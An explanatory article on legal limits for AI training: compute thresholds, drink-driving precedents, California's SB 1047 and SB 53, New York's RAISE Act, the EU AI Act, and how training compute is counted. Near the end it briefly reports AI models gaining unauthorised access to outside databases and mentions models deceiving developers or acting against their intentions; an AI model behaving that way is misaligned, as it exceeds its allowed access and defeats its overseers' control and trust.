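# Enforcing compute and capability limits on AI training without proof of harm

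## Training limits and rules that need no injury

A training limit is a legal rule that restricts how developers may make an artificial intelligence (AI) model, based on a measurable feature of the training or of the finished model. That feature is usually the amount of computation used in training, but it could also be what the model can do. A developer breaks such a rule by exceeding the limit, or by exceeding it without meeting the duties that then apply, even if the model never hurts anyone. Similar rules are common elsewhere in law, such as speed limits and blood-alcohol limits for drivers. Governments began applying rules of this kind to AI training in 2023.

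### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure its developer chose. A training run fits those numbers to data on a set of chips, which adjust the parameters as they process the data piece by piece. Most of the computation happens in pre-training, when the model learns from a large and varied body of material. Developers then refine the model with steps that use less computation, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

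Training compute can be counted because it is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), in a training run. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip can do each second. An article in a US law journal, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would reach 10^26 in the same time.

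Legal limits on AI training usually use compute or capability thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. A capability threshold is based on a level of ability shown in tests, such as skill at finding weaknesses in software.

Heim and Koessler set out the case for compute thresholds when both of those instruments were new. A developer has to budget for chips, so it can estimate a run's compute before starting, and an authority can learn about a dangerous model before it exists. Compute also roughly tracks ability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together, a pattern described by scaling laws. Ability at real tasks tends to rise as the error falls, though much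 less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Large runs also cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised chips, so a high threshold covers a few rich developers and exempts universities and small firms.

Heim and Koessler point out that a developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, so even evasion achieves part of what the regulator wants. Companies that rent out chips can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design.

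Compute limits have a weakness, because compute is only a proxy for risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a training run just under a fixed threshold would produce a model that had once required sixteen times as much compute. Heim and Koessler collect estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, added that developers had begun to shift compute from training models to running them, and that techniques such as distillation (training one model on the output of another) had made compute harder to account for. The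 amount of compute also doesn't indicate how many people will use a model, or for what.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not rely on compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an easily applied first filter. Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds more strongly, but they also want them used as a filter: high training compute triggers notification and testing, and the test results determine what restrictions the model needs. They accept precautionary restrictions tied directly to compute only if the authority can lift them once they prove unnecessary. A rule that forbids training runs above a compute limit would rely on compute more heavily than its advocates did in 2024.

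Capability thresholds measure danger more directly than compute thresholds, but developers can't test a model until they have trained it. A capability limit can therefore block a release or halt further training, but it cannot easily stop a first run from starting. People also disagree about which tests to trust, so it is harder for developers to know whether they have crossed a capability limit than a compute limit, which they can check early. The main doubt about compute limits is whether the amount of compute indicates danger.

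### Breaking a rule and causing harm

A threshold determines which training runs a rule covers, but not what a public authority or an injured person has to show before the developer faces any consequences. Laws set this requirement in two quite different ways.

Under harm-based liability, a claimant must show that they suffered damage and that the defendant's conduct caused it. The defendant then pays for the loss. If there is no damage, there is no claim, however reckless the conduct was. A conduct-based rule requires no injury, because the act itself is the breach. For example, US law caps lead in the accessible parts of children's products at 100 parts per million, and a manufacturer whose toys test above that limit has broken the rule whether or not a child falls ill. Such rules allow pre-harm enforcement, in which a public authority acts before any damage has occurred. The authority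 may seek a civil penalty, which is paid to the state and does not depend on anyone's loss, or in some fields a criminal conviction.

Compute can matter whether or not a rule requires proof of harm. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a court hearing a claim for damages might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer could have foreseen the harm. The amount of compute would be one piece of evidence among many in that case, but it is all or nearly all that an enforcer has to prove under a conduct-based rule.

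### How a number replaced proof of drunkenness

Drink-driving law went through this change within living memory. In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court traced the law's history from the state's first statute, in 1913, which barred any "intoxicated person" from driving on a public highway. Later versions prohibited driving under the influence. To convict, the state had to show that alcohol had appreciably impaired the defendant's ability to drive as a prudent, sober person would. The trial therefore had to establish the driver's condition long after it had passed.

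Scientists meanwhile learned to measure alcohol in blood, and in 1969 California's legislature added a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws from one fact unless the affected party disproves it. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.10 percent counted as under the influence unless the evidence raised a doubt. By 1972, 47 states had similar laws. The presumption made prosecution easier, but the jury still had to decide whether the driver had been impaired, and a defendant with any reading could avoid conviction by casting doubt on that.

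In 1981 the legislature kept the old offence and added a second, driving with 0.10 percent or more of alcohol in the blood. The new offence did not require proof of impairment. The court quoted Washington's highest court, "The statute does not presume, it defines," in rejecting the argument that the law merely presumed impairment and barred drivers from rebutting the presumption.

The state still had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the driver was over the limit while driving, although the test always comes afterwards. Police arrested Richard Burg at 2:25 in the morning, and a test 50 minutes later showed a blood alcohol level of 0.23 percent. The court treated such a result as circumstantial evidence of the earlier level. A defendant may challenge the test's accuracy, how it was administered, or the person who administered it, but a high tolerance for alcohol is no longer a useful defense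 to this charge.

Burg argued that the new offence gave drivers no fair warning, because nobody can feel the difference between 0.09 and 0.10 percent and so an ordinary person cannot know when he crosses the limit. The court accepted this but unanimously rejected his argument, calling it a claim that the law was "void for preciseness". The constitutional rule against vague laws is meant to guide the police and warn the public. An exact figure guides the police about as well as anything could, since it leaves an officer no discretion over where the line lies. As for the public, the judges held that the constitution requires fair warning but has never required that a person be able to check, just before committing the offence, whether he is over the limit. Someone who has drunk enough to come near 0.10 knows that he has been drinking, and a driver above 0.05 already risked conviction under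 the older offence. The state also gave out a free handbook with a chart for estimating one's level.

Burg complained that he could not tell when he was over the limit. A developer would have a harder time making that complaint about a compute threshold, because it can calculate its total in advance. The complaint would be stronger against a capability threshold, because abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow, and a developer might honestly not know that its model was over the threshold until the test results came back. The court answered that Burg knew he was drinking. Judges might apply the same reasoning to a company that knowingly trains at the frontier, but that is a guess.

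The choice of what to measure can affect which evidence is relevant. Police mostly test drivers' breath, and laboratories used a standard ratio to convert the result to a blood-alcohol figure, although the actual ratio varies from person to person. Defendants therefore called experts to testify that their own ratio was unusual. California's legislature, which had lowered the limit to 0.08 percent in 1989, responded in 1990 by adding a breath-alcohol limit to the statute. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), the majority of the California Supreme Court held that driving with that much alcohol in the breath was now itself the offence, so evidence about personal ratios was irrelevant. One of the two defendants, Donald Bransford, had a reading of 0.09, and the jury acquitted him of driving under the influence but convicted him of driving with a prohibited alcohol level. Justice Kennard objected that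 the majority had invented a crime of driving with alcohol in the breath, when the statute was ambiguous and courts must read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

A training limit can be drafted the same way. If the law prohibits training a dangerous model, the developer can bring experts to say that its model is harmless. Their testimony is irrelevant if the law instead prohibits exceeding 10^26 FLOP, counted by a method it prescribes, because the only dispute is then over the count. The drawback, as in Bransford's case, is that the rule will sometimes catch a developer whose model was no danger to anybody.

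### Where the comparison with alcohol is weak

People accept that drawback in drink-driving law largely because researchers have measured how crash risk rises with alcohol level. A 1964 study in Grand Rapids first quantified the link. Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, tested more than 3,000 drivers at the scene of their crashes in Virginia Beach over 20 months. A week after each crash, they returned to the same spot at the same hour and tested two passing drivers who had not crashed, about 6,000 in all. After adjustment for age and sex, drivers at 0.05 were about twice as likely to crash as sober ones, and drivers at 0.08 nearly four times as likely. At 0.15 the risk was 12 times as high, according to a summary by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. A legislature can use these figures to set a limit that matches the risk it is willing to tolerate.

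Nobody can draw the equivalent curve for training compute. Researchers have good measurements of how compute affects prediction error and rougher ones of how prediction error relates to ability, but they have no series of accidents from which to estimate how ability relates to catastrophe. Heim and Koessler acknowledge high uncertainty about the risk at any given level of compute, so a low threshold may catch many harmless models and a high one may miss dangerous ones. The alcohol curve is also stable because human bodies do not change much from decade to decade, whereas each improvement in algorithms changes what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

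A court may uphold a numerical limit even when no curve relates the measured quantity to risk. In 2012, Washington voters made it an offence to have five nanograms of THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, per millilitre of blood within two hours after driving. The science behind that figure is poor. Lacey and colleagues found no added crash risk among drivers who tested positive for THC once they allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and alcohol, and they noted that THC can stay in the body long after its effects have worn off. In *State v. Fraser* (2022), the Washington Supreme Court accepted that no THC level marks impairment in the way that 0.08 does for alcohol, but upheld the limit. It found enough of a connection to road safety because a reading above five nanograms suggests recent use in most people, recent use is linked to impaired driving, and the limit might deter people from driving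 after smoking.

A compute threshold could probably pass such a lenient test because compute is linked to capability. But the test covers only whether lawmakers had the power to pick a number, so a court can uphold a badly chosen limit, which the state then has to enforce.

### Proof, detection and deterrence

To enforce a training limit without waiting for harm, a state must be able to detect a breach and prove it. Police can prove a blood-alcohol offence with a quick test of the driver's body, but a training run has no equivalent test, and much of the evidence is in the developer's records. Detection is also difficult. Changing the drunk-driving offence did not put more police on the road. California made 338,344 drunk-driving arrests in 1982, yet studies cited by the California Supreme Court put a drinking driver's risk of arrest between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000. Letting companies decide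 for themselves whether a rule covers them can work even less well. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI rule that did this and met with widespread "null compliance". To detect breaches, a training limit would need verification, meaning checks by an outside party that declared training is as declared and that no undeclared training takes place.

Whether a sanction deters depends partly on the chance of being caught. A drunk driver with a 1-in-200 risk of arrest faces, on average, one two-hundredth of the penalty, and can weigh that against the convenience of driving home. An AI developer can likewise weigh its expected penalty against the commercial value of a leading model.

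## Laws that penalise a breach before any harm

California came close to adopting penalties of this kind for AI developers in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, said that no publicly known model was yet that large. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon made with a model's help, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

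### What SB 1047 required

The earliest version of SB 1047 came closest to forbidding a training run. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not, it had to put safeguards in place, including a way to shut the model down, and could not start training while there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, would use those capabilities to cause a critical harm. The bill used size to decide which models it covered, but only risk could bar a training run, so the state would have had to prove that a model posed an unreasonable risk before it was trained.

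The Assembly replaced that clause in June with a duty to take reasonable measures against such risks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the resulting bill did not create a licensing regime for AI or ban models above a compute threshold.

The remaining requirements were precautions. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for and manage the risk of critical harm. Before release, it had to test the model and install safeguards, and it could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior officer would sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General.

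### How the August amendments changed enforcement

Until August, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for any later violation. The Assembly committee's summary does not list harm as a condition for these penalties. Other remedies required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the summary does not make clear whether that limit applied to ordinary injunctions or only to damages and a full shutdown. A court could also order the developer to delete the model.

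Wiener amended the bill on August 15, and both houses passed it at the end of the month. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) allowed the Attorney General to obtain a penalty from a developer only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The percentages stayed at 10 and 30 but now applied to the cost of the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices. The maximum for a model just over the $100 million line was therefore about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

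The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction against any violation, whether or not it had caused harm. Calvin argued in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this power was narrower than it looked. California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the state would have had to show more than a missing document. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another of the bill's sponsors.

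Under the amended bill, a developer that skipped its safety tests would have owed no penalty unless somebody had been hurt or was about to be. A critic in Tech Policy Press complained that the state could now sue a developer only after its model had caused harm, which was largely right but overlooked the injunctions and the provision for imminent risk. Oddly, the bill was stricter with cloud companies. An operator of a large computing cluster that failed to check the identity of a customer with enough computing power to train a covered model would have risked a penalty of up to $50,000, and up to $100,000 for a repeat, even if no harm followed.

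Even where the state could sue, it would have had a lot to prove. The compute figure determined only whether the bill applied. Most cases would have depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, which replaced the stricter "reasonable assurance" in August. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other companies' protocols. These questions would have invited disputes between experts, which California had avoided in drink-driving law by making it an offence to drive with a blood-alcohol level at or above a set limit.

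### Anthropic's case for waiting

Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, set out the main argument against pre-harm enforcement in a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on July 23, before the amendments. It accepted that AI might soon enable catastrophes and that companies had too little incentive to prevent them, but it opposed letting the state sue over the quality of a company's safety work before anything had gone wrong.

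Anthropic argued that the state can enforce best practice in a mature industry because people know what best practice is. AI safety researchers were still trying to find out, so officials might force every company to adopt measures that did not work. As evidence, the company said that its leaders had spent months drafting a policy that ties safety measures to the abilities of each new model, and had found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience of building such models would probably find it even harder to tell what a safety plan required.

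Anthropic wanted the law to act through liability instead. Each developer would have to publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it. If a weakness in the protocol then materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic thought this would leave decisions to the people who understood the models best. It also thought sincere skeptics would accept the approach, since they could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril".

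But if a developer wrongly dismisses the risk that its model will help someone release a pathogen, most of the harm falls on other people, and the damages may exceed everything the company owns. In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in perhaps two or three years, once best practices were better established. It also thought that serious misuse of AI could arrive in one to three years. A catastrophe could therefore come before the rules, and until the rules arrived the public would rely on the fear of lawsuits to keep companies careful.

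The Assembly committee instead replied that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow, so making them legal duties should add little burden. This is a fair answer to the complaint about burden, but it doesn't address the ambiguities. A company can change a voluntary plan if a clause turns out to make no sense, but it may first have to argue with the Attorney General about what the clause meant if the plan is enforceable.

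Anthropic's July letter would have kept pre-harm enforcement only for developers that failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about one, or created an imminent and catastrophic risk to public safety. The first two grounds are far easier to prove than a lack of reasonable care, because an enforcer needs only the protocol and some evidence of what the company did, and doesn't have to decide whether the protocol was any good.

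The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though it was "not certain of this". It still worried about injunctions, which it called "a vector for overreach". It also worried about the yearly audits, because auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and the state would set binding rules for the auditors. The audits might therefore reintroduce a requirement that the state could no longer enforce directly through penalties.

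Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, over what Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, described as concerns about which models it covered. In his veto message, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. Because his objection was about coverage, the veto left open when the state should be able to sue.

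### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group. Its report, by Bommasani and colleagues, advised against relying on compute alone. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. The law took effect in January 2026.

The law still uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final text, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more compute than that, or has started a run meant to exceed it. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer can come under the law as soon as it begins a large run, but it does not need the state's approval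 for the run.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document much like SB 1047's protocol, and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a company that wrote down a high tolerance for risk and kept to it could comply in full.

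Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it releases the model, and large frontier developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

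Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. To win, the state must show that a document is missing or incomplete, a report was late, a company departed from its own framework, or a company made a false statement that the good-faith exception doesn't excuse. The state doesn't have to show that the breach harmed or endangered anyone, so SB 53 is stricter in this respect than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

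SB 53's penalties, however, are much smaller. An earlier draft allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and the changes that lowered that limit also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty is trivial for the largest developers, and the publicity might well hurt them more.

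SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, resembles the part of pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic had been willing to keep in 2024. But it omits the other half of Anthropic's proposal, which was to tie a developer's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its framework. The threat of that much larger liability was meant to back up small penalties like the ones California adopted.

### New York and Illinois

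New York similarly narrowed its RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53.

The rewritten act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework and report any safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. To seek penalties, the Attorney General must prove a missed duty or a false statement. The maximum is $1 million for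 a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private parties cannot sue under the act.

Illinois has followed with SB 315. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that SB 53 inspired both states' laws. They describe the shared approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

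### The European Union's presumption

The European Union's AI Act relies less on voluntary promises and imposes duties directly on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and which could do serious damage across the EU. Nobody can measure these properties directly, so the act uses compute to shift the burden of argument onto the provider.

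Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer (the "provider" in the act) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Notice will often be due before training has finished. The Commission has published guidance on how to count training compute.

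Article 52 then lets the provider argue in its notification that the model, because of its specific characteristics, doesn't present systemic risks even though it passed the threshold. The provider must include evidence. For instance, it might show that a model trained with a great deal of compute turned out weak. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, it rejects the argument and the model keeps its classification. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons and no sooner than six months after a designation.

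The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's abilities or impact match those of a model above it. It looks at other evidence, such as test results, the size of the training data and the number of users.

This resembles California's 1969 drink-driving presumption more than its 1981 offence. However, a driver who failed to rebut the presumption was likely to be convicted, whereas a provider that fails to rebut its presumption has broken no rule and only takes on more duties.

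Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission has approved, and those that don't follow it must show that their own methods are adequate.

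Only the Commission can enforce these rules, although companies that build products on a model may complain to it. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, several hundred times the most that California can impose for one violation.

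To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the provider intentionally or negligently breached a duty, refused to give the Commission access to the model, failed to take a measure the Commission requested, or gave a misleading answer to a request for information. As in the American states, the breach need not have harmed anyone.

### How far the EU can act on an uncertain risk

Proportionality is one of two principles of EU law that affect how hard the Commission can press a provider when the evidence of danger is thin. It requires a measure to be suitable for a legitimate aim and no more burdensome than necessary. In *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, the European Court of Justice explained that authorities must choose the least onerous of the suitable measures, and that its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. But the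 court upheld the ban, and it gives lawmakers wide latitude in complicated matters and strikes down only measures that are manifestly inappropriate.

The precautionary principle allows the authorities to act before science has settled whether a danger is real. The EU's Court of First Instance explained its limits in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people, and Pfizer objected that nobody had proved this. The court held that the authorities could act without conclusive proof, but only after a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed, and not on a purely hypothetical risk. It upheld the ban because there was some evidence for the danger, even though scientists disagreed about how strong it was.

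Judges have developed this principle mainly for health, food and the environment, so it is uncertain how they would apply it to AI. If they followed *Pfizer*, the Commission could probably defend an order to restrict a model based on worrying test results, but would struggle to defend one based on compute alone. The AI Act already reflects some of this caution, since the Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only where its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The right to rebut the presumption also makes the 10^25 threshold easier to defend, because a provider with a harmless model can contest the classification.

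None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. A company may train with 10^27 FLOP in California or New York as long as it publishes the required documents, follows its framework and tells the truth. In the EU it must also control the resulting model's risks. The Commission can have a dangerous model taken off the market, but that power covers the supply of a model, not the decision to train one. Some bills in the US Congress would license or ban large runs, but none has become law.

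### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own safety framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

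OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, which it said its tests hadn't found in this model. OpenAI conceded the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The two sides disputed what OpenAI's document meant, which they could do without disagreeing about how dangerous the model was. Anthropic had described the same difficulty with its own policy two years earlier. Because each company writes the rules that bind it, a vague framework is safer for it than a precise one, which gives the state something definite to enforce. A company can also revise its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed these frameworks must be as one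 of the choices California still has to make. If the state accepts vague frameworks, it will be able to prove few violations.

California also has limited means of checking whether what a company says is true. It can read what developers publish, and it receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. But with the audit requirement gone, no outsider regularly checks whether a company's practices match its framework. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system of independent evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

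Part of the problem is how the law defines an incident. To satisfy opponents, the legislature limited several categories to events that cause actual harm, such as a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that AI models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If nobody is injured, the developer may not have to report such a break-in unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In such cases, the state gets no warning until somebody is hurt, even though the law can penalise a breach before any harm.

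The Commission is better able to investigate. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If the answers don't satisfy it, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. These powers are new, and there appears to be no public record of a fine under Article 101 or a penalty under SB 53.

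## Counting the compute of a training run

The duties described above begin at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and at 10^26 in California and New York. The developer estimates a training run's total compute from either the design of the model or the running time of the chips. Both methods appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

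### The two formulas

Counting from the design takes two facts about the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Tokens are words and word fragments.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes two operations per parameter. The chips then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains that this backward pass involves two calculations, each taking about as many operations as the forward pass, which brings the total to six. The paper leaves out attention, the step in which a model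 relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than 10 percent of the compute in the models studied.

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so P should include only the active ones. The compute estimates in *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, follow this rule. Counting all the parameters instead can change which laws apply. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them on each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold, while counting only the active ones gives 6 × 10^24, which is under the European one.

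Counting from the chips requires no knowledge of the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve on average. Utilisation is well below 100 percent in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from each other.

### A worked example from 2024

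Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is old by the standards of the field, but Meta published enough about it to try both formulas. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total that Meta reports.

For the chip method, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page covering the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists 30.84 million chip-hours of training on Nvidia H100s, so N × L is about 1.1 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 percent, depending on the stage of training, and 41 percent for its main setup of 16,384 chips.

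| Method | Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × P × D | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| N × L × H × U | 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| N × L × H × U | 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| N × L × H × U | 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| N × L × H × U | 100% utilisation (upper limit) | 1.1 × 10^26 |

At 41 percent utilisation, the chip method gives a total 19 percent higher than 6 × P × D, the formula based on the model's design. Downtime probably explains some of the gap. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and useful training took up a little over 90 percent of the elapsed time. If the listed chip-hours include idle time, removing a tenth of them lowers the estimate to about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The 6 × P × D total is also slightly low, because the formula omits attention. Nvidia's benchmark for the same model counts 2.17 ×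 10^16 operations for an example training sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9 percent more than the formula gives. At that rate, the whole run would also come to about 4.1 × 10^25.

By every realistic estimate, the model's training compute was about four times the European threshold and less than half the American one, so Meta and an authority would have little to dispute. The last row of the table is more troubling because it shows how a company that rents out chips could overestimate a run. The company knows how many chips its customer used and for how long, but it may not know how efficiently the customer ran them. If it assumed peak speed throughout, it would wrongly report this run as over 10^26 operations.

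An investigator can also miscount by assuming the wrong number format. An H100's peak speed doubles to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so the wrong assumption would put the total off by a factor of two. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so a developer can't lower its total by using less precise arithmetic. The developer's own figures still need to be verified.

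### What else belongs in the total

Most of these numbers describe pre-training. A law that counted only pre-training would give developers a reason to move compute into later stages, which also make models more capable. The AI Act's preamble therefore counts compute from all activities meant to improve a model's abilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

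Reinforcement learning falls under this rule, although the Commission doesn't name it. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts uses compute too. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to generate and about six to learn from. If a developer generates ten attempts and trains on one, each token it trains on takes about 26 operations per parameter in total, compared with six under the usual formula.

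The Commission addresses this problem for synthetic data, which is training material that a model produced. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, since a provider may not be able to tell that data from other public data.

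A developer that starts from an existing model's parameters, or merges several models, must add the compute that produced those parameters to the new model's total. If it instead trains a new model by distillation, the compute used to train the older model (the teacher) doesn't count. A developer can therefore keep a model below 10^25 FLOP even though many of its abilities come from a teacher trained with far more than that.

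The Commission also leaves out safety testing, the training of separate models that only score another model's attempts, and experiments that contributed only lessons for the staff. The last exclusion is sensible, but it depends heavily on the developer's own account. Discarded samples count if the process that generated them also produced usable data, but not if the whole data-generation experiment failed and the developer threw the results away. An outsider would find it hard to tell these cases apart.

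### Error margins and the duty to notify

Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent, but they must document their assumptions. The two estimates for Llama differ by less than this margin. The margin matters only near the threshold, where an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could mean a true total of 1.04 × 10^25.

An authority would struggle to penalise a provider in that position for staying silent, because the error would be within the margin the Commission allows. A legislature could avoid this problem by prescribing one formula and one list of what to include, much as California did with breath tests, though it would have to update the list as training methods changed.

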